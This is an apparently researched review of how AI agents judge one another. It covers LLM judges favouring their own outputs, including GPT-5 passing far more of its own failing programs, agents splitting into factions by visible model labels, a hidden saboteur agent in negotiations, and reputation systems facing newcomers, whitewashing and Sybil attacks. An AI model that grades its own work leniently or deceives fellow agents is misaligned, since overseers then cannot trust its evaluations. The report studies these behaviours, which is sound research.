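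All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, instead reanalysed the original 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favoured its own prose. After allowing for how much each writer's texts appealed to all judges and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, he found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to +4.6). The data therefore rule out a large preference for their own prose but not a small one. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the counts.

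If models share a taste, B's operator would need only one rewrite by a good model to make B's card more attractive to every client. If each model prefers its own prose, a card that appeals to one client might put off another. Laurito and colleagues worry that a shared taste would force people who write for themselves to pay for a model or lose business.

The preference isn't the same for every kind of text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between unlabelled literary passages by a person and by an AI picked the AI's 49.5% of the time. According to the original abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those by people or other models, even when the quality was equal. That conflicts with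 Żatuchin's result, though differences in the texts or models could explain why.

### Recognition or predictability

Researchers have offered two explanations for why a model acting as a judge might favour its own unlabelled text. The first is that the judge recognises the text as its own and treats it better. According to Chae and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues argued in the same year that recognition isn't needed, because judges give higher scores to any text they find predictable.

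A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity, the usual measure of predictability, is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words that come next, so a mean of 1 in 10 gives a perplexity of 10. A model mostly writes words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text tends to have a low perplexity for it. The same text may have nearly as low a perplexity for another model with similar training, which would fit the shared preferences in Laurito and colleagues' data.

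If predictability causes the preference, a judge should stop favouring itself when the other texts are just as predictable, but if the cause is recognition, what should matter is whether the judge thinks a text is its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked both explanations on computer programs, where running a test shows whether the program works. Models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate for unrelated models' failing programs, so a ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with itself.

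For nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the program as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability alone doesn't explain the leniency. The gap between recognised and unrecognised work was much smaller on other tasks. When judges checked whether a text followed simple instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09 respectively.

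Even the result on programs has another possible explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to identify their own answer picked the one they judged best. A judge that misses a bug might likewise identify the program as its own because it looks correct.

The judge may also miss the same mistakes as the writer. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 2% of those by unrelated models. Strong models tend to make subtler mistakes, which could explain some of the gap. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, it was still at least five times as lenient with itself. Missing the same mistakes would produce this leniency even if the judge neither recognised nor liked the style.

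Style seems to explain part of models' preference for their own answers. Żatuchin cites Chen, Wang and colleagues, who found that self-preference fell by a third to a half when they rewrote both answers in the same style. Much of the rest may be a measurement problem. Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

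### Scoring other agents' conversations

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring one agent's opinion of another, because the judges scored whole conversations. Seven models responded to complaints from simulated customers, and four of the seven also scored how fairly each agent had treated the customer. To measure favouritism, the researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three.

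Every judge favoured its own model most. Llama 3.3 scored its own conversations 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, Qwen3 0.19, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.15 and GPT-5 only 0.09. Ng and colleagues describe this as a preference for the judge's own model family, but GPT-5 marked down GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, by 0.12, and DeepSeek favoured GPT-5 almost as much as itself.

The bonuses barely changed the order of the agents. All four judges, including DeepSeek, ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second, and the bonus Llama gave itself only raised it to fifth place. GPT-5 favoured itself the least of the judges on this task but by far the most on programs, so a model's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another.

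### Wrong names and borrowed styles

A purchasing agent that can't identify a translator's model from its prose could ask, but the translator may be unable to answer correctly. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey of 102 models that were asked questions such as "What is your name?" without instructions telling them the answer. More than a third identified as another model at least once (the post gives the number as both 36 and 38). Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 39% of its responses, and introduced itself to one user as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another.

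An operator who lets an agent fill in its own card could unintentionally publish the wrong provider. The operator can prevent this by telling the agent which model it runs on.

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, so style was a better guide than the name for that model. But Desai and colleagues' three best readers attributed at least 89% of the newer Kimi K3's texts to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company. The researchers consider this consistent with reports that the two companies trained their models on Claude's output.

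Suppose a directory lists 100 translators, half running on Claude and half on these two models. A reader that recognises 98% of the Claude texts and mistakes 89% of the others for Claude would attribute about 94 translators to Claude, but only 49 of those (52%) would run on it. The reader's near-perfect score on the big companies' texts would be little help here.

A card and the translations may also come from different writers, and so differ in style, for example if A's operator used a famous model only for the description. Instructions also affect style. A business may tell its agent to be formal, brief or chatty, whereas Desai and colleagues' models wrote from plain briefs.

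Deliberate disguise probably also works, although Desai and colleagues tested it only on human authors. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote private peer reviews to hide the reviewers' style, the share that Opus 5.5 and Argon could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus 5.5 could also imitate people. Given only a Reddit username and forum, it wrote two comments in that user's style. For 45% of the users it said it knew and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to them.

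### From liking a text to trusting its writer

None of these experiments tested whether a judge would hand over money, data or a task because of how another agent wrote. Laurito and colleagues infer that models would favour AI agents as trade partners, but their judges chose products, papers and films, and lost nothing by choosing badly. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, they instructed the judge to pick a product if the options were more or less functionally identical. Style, like a source's name, can decide a choice more easily when the options are that similar.

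The closest evidence on how agents treat each other concerns generosity, and it suggests that style matters little. In Cassel and colleagues' purchasing test, Claude responded to the name it saw and hardly at all to the underlying model, even though the other agent's writing may have given clues to it. Groups of agents have also split by visible label rather than by underlying model.

There is good evidence that style can sway which text a model prefers, and that the best models can often infer the provider from style. The evidence that they use this inference to decide whom to trust is weak. Style could still keep B off a shortlist, because the purchasing agent may read only the two cards at that stage. An auditor could test for an effect on trust itself by rewriting B's messages in the style of another company's model while keeping its translations and test results the same. The auditor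 would then see whether the purchasing agent becomes more willing to send B the price list or skip a paid check.

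## What happens to a group of agents when labels are visible?

Translating a long contract may take a team of agents, with some translating, some checking technical terms and some proofreading. If the agents run on different companies' models, the software that connects them may show each model's name beside its messages. Agents could then trust or distrust each other because of those names, and one agent's preference could change what the others do next.

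### Two games that need agreement

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents that had to reach a common decision. The agents came from up to five open-weight model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice.

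In the game Leader Election, the group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In another game, Exclusion, the agents voted on whom to remove, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. The group won if it shrank to a set size in time. For nine agents in equal groups, for example, that size was three. No agent earned anything by supporting its own model family.

Some groups saw no model names, and others saw each agent's true family. A third set saw shuffled names, so an agent running on Qwen might read that it was a Gemma agent. When the researchers asked agents with false names which family they belonged to, the agents repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. Other groups saw colours such as teal and coral instead of family names.

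Del Giudice and colleagues built an "agreement graph", a map of who voted like whom, to find out whether a group had split. Whenever one agent sent its vote to another, the researchers checked whether the recipient cast the same vote in the next round. The more often it did, the stronger the link between the two. An algorithm then divided the graph into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researchers scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 if they were unrelated to 1 if they matched exactly. They called a group factional only if its clusters matched the labels and agents with the same label also had stronger links on average.

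The table shows the average scores for nine agents in three equal groups.

| What the agents saw | What the clusters are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True family | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True family | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Name shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True family | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colour shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
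| Shuffled colours | Colour shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Across both games and all group sizes, the agents split along the visible label in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, and in none of the 12 without labels. Each experiment had 50 runs. Every group also split when the labels were colours, so the effect doesn't require a provider's reputation.

The score measures more than willingness to follow another agent. A pair that never exchanged a message has no link, so clusters can also form because agents prefer to contact others with the same label. A recipient may also vote the same way as the sender for its own reasons.

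Agents may also have used labels as a convenient way to coordinate. In Exclusion, they had to choose targets among peers that otherwise looked alike. One agent proposed removing a "Gpt" agent because this would reduce that faction from three members to two and leave the others at three. The instructions for Leader Election may have encouraged blocs too, since they asked agents to judge who should represent the group to humans. Groups without labels didn't split under the same instructions, but labels might have had less effect under different ones.

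### What the split costs

Groups that saw true family names needed 30% more rounds on average than groups without labels and generated 55% more tokens, the units in which models process text. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for groups without labels. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was so hard that only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups and no labelled groups won.

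| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true names | Rounds without labels | Rounds with true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
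| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

The voting rules help explain this damage. A leader of nine agents needs seven votes. If three blocs of three each back their own candidate, nobody wins, and even two blocs together are one vote short. In Exclusion, six votes are enough to remove one of nine agents, so two blocs can still do it together. But with 12 agents a removal takes eight votes, which is more than two blocs of three have. This may be why labels did more damage in the larger Exclusion games.

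Labelled and unlabelled groups contained the same mix of models, so the mix can't explain the difference between them. Mixing models may itself weaken coordination, though. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a survival game, teams of different models coordinated less well than teams of identical ones but made more progress on tasks that didn't require coordination.

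Neither voting game has a right answer, so Del Giudice and colleagues also used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. The agents discussed a question and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. Visible names again split the groups and lowered their success rate. A run failed if the leader was wrong or if the group elected nobody, so the drop doesn't show how much worse the answers themselves were.

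In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer to an astronomy question but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, it received the wrong answer from two Qwen agents and adopted it. The group later elected the first agent's choice and answered incorrectly. This is one selected example, but it shows a model's name influencing whom an agent supported and, apparently, what it believed.

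### Whose votes agents adopt

Del Giudice and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to copying a peer's vote. Without labels, this probability hardly depended on whether the peer belonged to the same family. With labels, the models were generally more likely to copy peers that carried their own family's label. When the names were shuffled, this preference depended on the name shown, not the peer's actual family. The effect varied by model. GPT-OSS, for example, didn't favour its own family's votes in Exclusion when the names were true.

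The researchers also checked whether agents were responding to a familiar style. Messages were slightly more predictable to models from the same true family, but this difference stayed small and didn't follow the false names, so it can't explain why the groups split along those names.

The agents in these games had no record of how good the others were. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that a peer's stated track record influenced the answers of three small open-weight models more than the peer's professional status did. A visible record might weaken the effect of a family name, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test this.

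### Small favours among twenty agents

Most agents will interact in pairs more often than they vote. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) simulated such encounters among 20 agents over 500 turns. All the agents in a run used the same model, one of six small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. In each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose whether to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise it.

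The simulation scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment added 0.15 to both agents' trust in each other and cooperation added 0.20, while a neutral response changed nothing. The agents saw their own scores before they acted. Lee's "trust" is therefore a tally of past acts and doesn't show whether an agent would rely on another when something was at stake.

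When the labels were hidden, agents trusted the two groups almost equally, with average differences below 0.01. When the labels were visible, agents on all six models trusted their own group more, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). When agents saw a label only twice per turn instead of 21 times, between 34% and 80% of the effect remained. But the pairs with high mutual trust clustered by group only with Qwen3 and Falcon.

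In one run, a Qwen3 agent from Kappa had the same trust score, 0.50, for two other agents, one from Tilon and one from Kappa. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the Kappa agent.

### Why counting actions misses the bias

With labels visible, Llama 3.1 agents complimented their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other group, which works out at roughly 91% of encounters against 79%. An auditor who only counted how often agents complimented, cooperated or criticised would have seen almost no sign of this bias. The extra compliments for one group offset the missing ones for the other, so compliments stayed at about 85% of actions, and no action's share changed by more than 0.6 points when labels became visible.

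The totals changed more in four of the other models. Qwen3, for example, cooperated more and complimented less once it saw labels. That change alone doesn't show whether it treated one group better than another. No model became more likely to criticise or gossip.

To detect the bias, the auditor has to count each type of action separately by the labels of both the acting and receiving agents. A purchasing agent might send the same number of follow-up orders and no more complaints than before, but place nearly all of those orders with translators that run on a famous model.

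In a repeat of the experiment, agents mentioned a group label in 7% to 31% of the explanations they gave when labels were visible, and in about 1% or fewer when labels were hidden. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral response by saying that the two groups were rivals, although there was no rivalry in its instructions.

### How much comes from the simulation's own rules

Lee describes small differences that compound over 500 turns into lasting inequality. But 20 agents form 380 ordered pairs, so each agent acts towards any particular other agent only about 1.3 times in a run. It is on the receiving end about as often, which makes 2.6 encounters per pair. If agents are 11.9 percentage points more likely to compliment their own group, and a compliment adds 0.15, the expected gap in trust is

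2.6 × 0.15 × 0.119 ≈ 0.05

Llama's actual gap was 0.033, which is smaller than the estimate, probably because scores can't rise above 1. Simple addition is therefore enough to produce the gap, without feedback in which trust leads to kinder acts and then to more trust. Half of the estimate comes from the rule that a compliment raises both agents' trust, whatever the recipient thinks of it.

Lee also ran the trust rules without language models and reports a steeper relationship, with each percentage point of favouritism adding 0.012 to the gap. At that rate, Llama's gap would be 0.14, four times the actual figure. Lee's own check for Llama comes closer to the actual figure because it uses a difference of 5.3 points, taken from a condition in which agents could cooperate only a limited number of times.

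The gap was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects longer runs to widen it. But under these rules it should eventually shrink. Kind acts raise trust and neutral ones leave it unchanged, so if unkind acts stay rare, every score will rise towards 1. In a real market, the gap could last longer because agents can choose their partners, and a translator that gets no work can't correct a mistaken belief about its group.

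### From simulations to working agents

Groups can also persist when agents have no lasting attachment to their labels. In one of Chen's experiments, agents in three groups were offered free moves to another group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, they accepted at most 10% of these offers. Agents that stayed usually said they did so because members of their group had repaid their support. But after scripted rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along, 92% to 100% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave.

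The main weakness of Del Giudice and colleagues' and Lee's evidence is that both tested only open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones. However, some of the newest models ignored a bare label in Chen's experiments but still copied favouritism they observed, so a leading model might join a faction that weaker models had started.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in an experiment. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, reports that leading models correctly inferred a study's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases. When the auditors repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group effects often disappeared or reversed. The audit covers simulations of human society, while this section is about the agents themselves. But Lee's arbitrary groups closely resemble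 those in a famous psychology experiment, so the agents may have been imitating it.

Agents in open settings may influence each other less than these simulations suggest. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents there barely adapted to those they interacted with. The paper didn't test the effect of labels, and Moltbook's agents, unlike those in the voting games, didn't need to agree on anything.

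*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the agents reached no consensus despite frequent contact, and attributes this to their strong tendency to continue as they had begun.

Individual agents also lost little by favouring their own group in these simulations. A deadlocked election was a failure for the whole group, but no agent lost more than the others. Lee tested a partial trade-off by limiting each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. The trust gap didn't grow significantly in any model, and in Llama it fell from 0.033 to 0.009. However, compliments remained unlimited, so agents could still favour their group without giving anything up.

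A purchasing agent loses something when it favours a worse translator, so a meaningless label should affect its choices less. But some labels may help an agent protect itself among strangers, for instance when an operator's name reveals whose interests another agent serves. Hiding model names from agents, as Del Giudice and colleagues propose, therefore suits a translation team with one owner better than an open market.

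## How do reputation systems judge newcomers?

A purchasing agent that can't see a translator's provider, or ignores it, can use the translator's record of past jobs. Researchers have spent more than 20 years developing systems that turn such records into scores. When a translator has no record, several of these systems judge it by the group it belongs to.

### From a record to a score

The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well, but a translator with one good job would then look perfect. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by treating the translator's chance of doing a good job as an unknown number. At first, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad jobs, the expected value is

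score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The system scores every translator as if they had begun with one good job and one bad one. A translator with seven good jobs and one bad one scores 0.8, one with a single good job scores 0.67, and one with no jobs scores 0.5.

The system adds up ratings from different clients. A client can split a rating between good and bad if a translation was accurate but late, or give a large job more weight than a trivial one. Old ratings can also count for less, because agents change. If each new rating cuts the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the total weight of all ratings stays below 10, and even a flawless translator can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. The importer needed 90% confidence before it would risk its price list. A new translator would reach that score after eight flawless jobs if old ratings kept their full weight, and after 16 if they faded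 at this rate.

Jøsang and Ismail also discount reports from clients with weak reputations. Suppose a client reports that a translator did seven good jobs and one bad one. If the client has eight good ratings and no bad ones, their formula counts the report as about 3.1 good jobs and 0.4 bad ones, and the translator's score is 0.74 instead of 0.8. If the client has no ratings, its report has no effect on the score, so a newcomer can't vouch for other agents.

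An agent that does good work may still be a poor judge of others, so TRAVOS, a model from 2006, gives more weight to reports from agents whose earlier reports proved accurate. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FIRE, another 2006 model, as a weighted average of the agent's own dealings with another agent, reports from witnesses, certified references and trust based on the other agent's role. Only the last is available for a translator that has never had a client.

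### The first score

Most reputation systems treat all unknown agents alike, which Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman call naive in *Stage* (2016). In the beta reputation system, every newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, so if established translators average 0.8, a newcomer loses nearly every comparison even if it is just as good. Jøsang and Ismail noticed in 2002 that most websites with reputation systems did little to help new merchants gain trust. They found one exception, a service from Consumer Reports, whose staff made test purchases.

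Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, let the system's operator choose the starting point. For ratings that are either good or bad, their score is

score = (*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

where *a* is a base rate. They suggest using the average of the whole community, which the operator can raise or lower to make entry easier or harder. An operator could go one step further and use the average of the newcomer's group. If 90% of jobs by translators on the famous company's model go well, and 50% of jobs by those on the little-known one, newcomers from the two groups start far apart.

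| Record | Famous model (*a* = 0.9) | Little-known model (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One good job | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| One bad job | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The group's influence fades quickly for translators that get work, but some newcomers may never get any if clients hire only translators that score at least 0.8. A newcomer on the famous model qualifies immediately, while one on the little-known model would first need three good jobs in a row, and no client that follows the rule will give it the first job. Even if it completed ten jobs, eight of them good, it would still fall short, while a translator on the famous model with the same record would qualify.

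This is statistical discrimination in another notation. After *n* jobs, the record has a weight of *n*/(*n* + 2) and the group a weight of 2/(*n* + 2), compared with *n*/(*n* + 4) and 4/(*n* + 4) after *n* test pages in the earlier example based on Phelps's formula. The constant, here 2, should be larger when the group's members differ less. With a base rate of 0.9, a constant of 2 implies that translators' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the real figure were 5 points, the right constant would be 35, and the group would outweigh the record for the first 34 jobs. Jøsang and Haller recommend 2 but allow a larger constant where the operator has good prior information.

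### Learning stereotypes from experience

An agent can also work out base rates from its own dealings. Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011), in *Trust beyond reputation*, built a model called StereoTrust that does this, and they openly call the result a stereotype. An agent using it first looks for features that separate its honest past partners from the dishonest ones. It measures how mixed a set of partners is by its entropy,

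entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of honest partners. Entropy is 1 for an even mix and 0 if all partners are of one kind. Suppose half of the purchasing agent's 20 past translators were honest. If eight of the ten on the famous model were honest, and two of the ten on other models, knowing the provider lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.72. If six of the ten with smooth descriptions were honest, and four of the ten with clumsy ones, knowing the style lowers it only to 0.97. The provider is the better feature to keep.

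The agent then gives each group a beta score and averages the scores of every group a stranger belongs to, weighting each by the number of past jobs with that group. Suppose the agent has bought 40 jobs from translators on the famous model, 36 of them good, and 10 from translators in an open directory, 5 of them good. The groups score 0.88 and 0.50, and a stranger that belongs to both gets 0.80. The famous model counts for more because the agent has used it more often, not because it is a better predictor of a stranger's work than the directory.

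Liu and colleagues tested the model on Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. They grouped people by the product categories, such as books, in which they had written or rated reviews, then predicted the average rating of each person's reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from stereotypes alone were off by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.13 for reports from others alone and 0.05 for a refined version that used both. But more than 91% of the ratings on the site were positive, so the agents had few bad experiences to learn from and tended to overrate people.

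In a harsher, simulated version of the site, 40% of the 200 agents were dishonest. The simulation was designed so that honest and dishonest agents mostly wrote in different categories, which made the groups informative. The table shows the average errors.

| Evidence | Honest agents | Dishonest agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes alone | 0.131 | 0.259 | 0.179 |
| Reports alone | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
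| Stereotypes and reports | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

Stereotypes improved the predictions when the agent also had reports. Alone, they were less accurate than the reports, and their errors were twice as large for dishonest agents as for honest ones. There are no reports on a translator that nobody has hired, so the purchasing agent would have only stereotypes when it most needs to detect a cheat.

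The model also depends on profiles that are accurate and hard to forge. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because a third party usually maintains the profiles, as eBay does for its sellers. But a translator's Agent Card is written by its own operator. In the example above, a dishonest translator in the open directory could raise its score from 0.50 to 0.80 by naming the famous model on its card.

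### Borrowed stereotypes

A client that is also new to the market has no stereotypes of its own. Liu and colleagues let such clients use other agents' stereotypes, giving more weight to agents whose earlier stereotypes proved accurate. With this method, estimates by clients with fewer than five past dealings were off by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.143 when they asked agents at random.

Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a related method in 2010. A learning algorithm predicts the outcome of a job from all of a stranger's visible features, instead of sorting agents into groups, and the agent combines the prediction with any reports about the stranger. Their 2013 paper, *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, describes how agents can share these predictions, which gives a whole class of agents a "stereotypical reputation". Burnett and his colleagues report that this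 helps agents evaluate strangers when direct experience and individual reports are scarce.

Sharing reports can also magnify a little bad luck. Suppose one client hires two translators on the little-known model and both do poor work. The client's score for the group is 0.25. If four other clients report the same two failures as their own experience, an agent that adds up all five reports counts ten failures and gives the group a score of 0.08. Jøsang and Ismail's method of combining reports assumes that they are independent and that nobody counts the same one twice. An agent can hardly check this if the other clients send only numbers.

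According to Burnett and colleagues, stereotyping can also help agents detect unwanted bias in the opinions they receive. For example, a purchasing agent might notice that one reporter's ratings match its own experience except when the translator runs on a particular company's model. It could then correct or ignore those ratings. But it can only notice this if it has used translators on that model itself, which it won't have done if it believed the reporter from the start.

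### Do language models use a record when they have one?

These systems calculate scores with fixed formulas, while a language-model agent may read the record itself. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn from a record which peers to believe. In the first experiment, two small models answered mathematics and programming questions after seeing two peers' answers. The record covered five earlier questions, all of which one peer had answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

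After training the models to answer correctly, Zhou and colleagues switched the peers, so that the previously reliable one was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics, and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% in programming. The models had mostly learned to judge the current answers and ignore the record. The peers could still mislead them, however. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell to 48.7%, compared with 64.9% for a version trained to answer alone.

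The remedy was to split the task in two. The model first received only the record and wrote a short profile of each peer. It then received the new question, the peers' answers and its profiles, but not the record. Qwen answered every test question correctly in both subjects when training also rewarded it for naming the reliable peer and the peers explained their reasoning.

Larger models could do this without extra training, and the leading ones in the study named the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. In the hardest test, one of four peers was honest and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions where the peers gave only answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% without the record and 100% with the two-step method, and GPT-5.2 scored 92.5% and 97.5%. The test had only 40 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro got four more right and GPT-5.2 got two more. Zhou and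 colleagues also didn't give the large models the record in a single step, so it is unclear whether these models would use a record without being led through it. Chen's point-sharing experiment suggests that many would, since most of the OpenAI models it tested followed an individual's record over its group's when the final choice showed no labels.

An agent that relies on its peers' records becomes less accurate when those records no longer predict how the peers will behave. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the peers switched roles.

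### Knowing whom to trust and still failing

Choosing the right peer is enough when the task is to copy an answer, but most dealings between agents require more. Sarker and colleagues had five agents negotiate over projects such as delivery hubs in a city. A deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent's goal was for every negotiation to fail, which it hid behind a plausible role. The same five agents negotiated 20 times, and each carried over only its trust scores for the other four from one negotiation to the next.

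In one version, the agents counted each other's good conduct, such as keeping a commitment, and bad conduct, such as contradicting an earlier statement, and a program calculated beta scores from the counts. In the others, they scored each other with a fixed rubric or by their own criteria. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments with every method, compared with 25% for random guessing.

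Honest agents' beta scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents recorded much less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't have told a saboteur with a long history from a newcomer at 0.5. Showing how much evidence is behind each score would help, but the negotiating agents didn't see that either.

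Knowing who the saboteur was didn't by itself lead to more deals. The table shows how often groups of Grok agents reached agreement. The advice explained how to use trust scores when proposing and voting.

| What the agents had | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta scores without advice | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| The same beta scores with advice | 49.0% | 66.0% |
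| All scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Without advice, no scoring method produced a significant gain for either model. With one hard bargainer, adding advice to the same scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 30.5 points. With two hard bargainers, the difference could be due to chance. The advice helped much less when every score was 0.5, so its effect depended on informative scores. Gemini hardly benefited from the advice.

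Every negotiation had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. In about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers, one of the bargainers voted against such a deal, as did the saboteur. That bargainer usually distrusted the right agent, but it took into account that its own vote would therefore decide the outcome in fewer than 1% of cases. Similarly, a purchasing agent could give a translator a high score and still pay for a check that the score makes unnecessary.

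Sarker and colleagues also varied how much Grok agents trusted each other at the start. Starting trust at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the share of assessments that identified the saboteur by 14 percentage points and made no clear difference to the agreement rate (51.5% and 53.5%). Initial suspicion did the honest agents little harm because all five had to keep negotiating with each other and could earn better scores. An open market doesn't guarantee a newcomer that chance to improve its score.

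## Why do reputation systems for AI agents fail?

The five agents in Sarker and colleagues' experiment kept the same names throughout, and no other agents could join. In an open market, an operator can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. It can also run many names at once and have them praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. Researchers worked out how both tactics limit reputation systems long before agents were built on language models.

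### What a free name costs

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), Friedman and Resnick analysed a market in which players meet in random pairs. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's past actions. After every round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

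If players can't change their names, they can all cooperate and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and meet partners who trust it again. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheats. Then nobody would gain from cheating, but a single typing error or malicious player would destroy the market.

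A more robust solution is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, which newcomers put up with until they are established too. A player that cheats gains 1 point but has to start again as a newcomer, and then loses 2 points, compared with mutual cooperation, each time an established player cheats it. In a large market where players stay for a long time, cheating newcomers about half the time is therefore enough to cancel the gain.

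Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one with dues, in which established players cheat newcomers. Established players have to earn enough more than newcomers, or they would cheat each other and come back under new names. Dues create this difference with the least waste, because the pair still earns 1 point in total, while both would earn nothing if neither cooperated. With dues, the market loses a share α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation, where α is the share of players that leave each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth leave and 14% if a quarter do.

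In the translation market, the dues could be a discount. Suppose a translator can make $1,000 by selling a client's price list and then abandoning its name. If clients pay every new translator $100 below the usual price for each of its first ten jobs, starting again under a new name costs the cheat the $1,000 it gained. But an honest new translator also loses $1,000.

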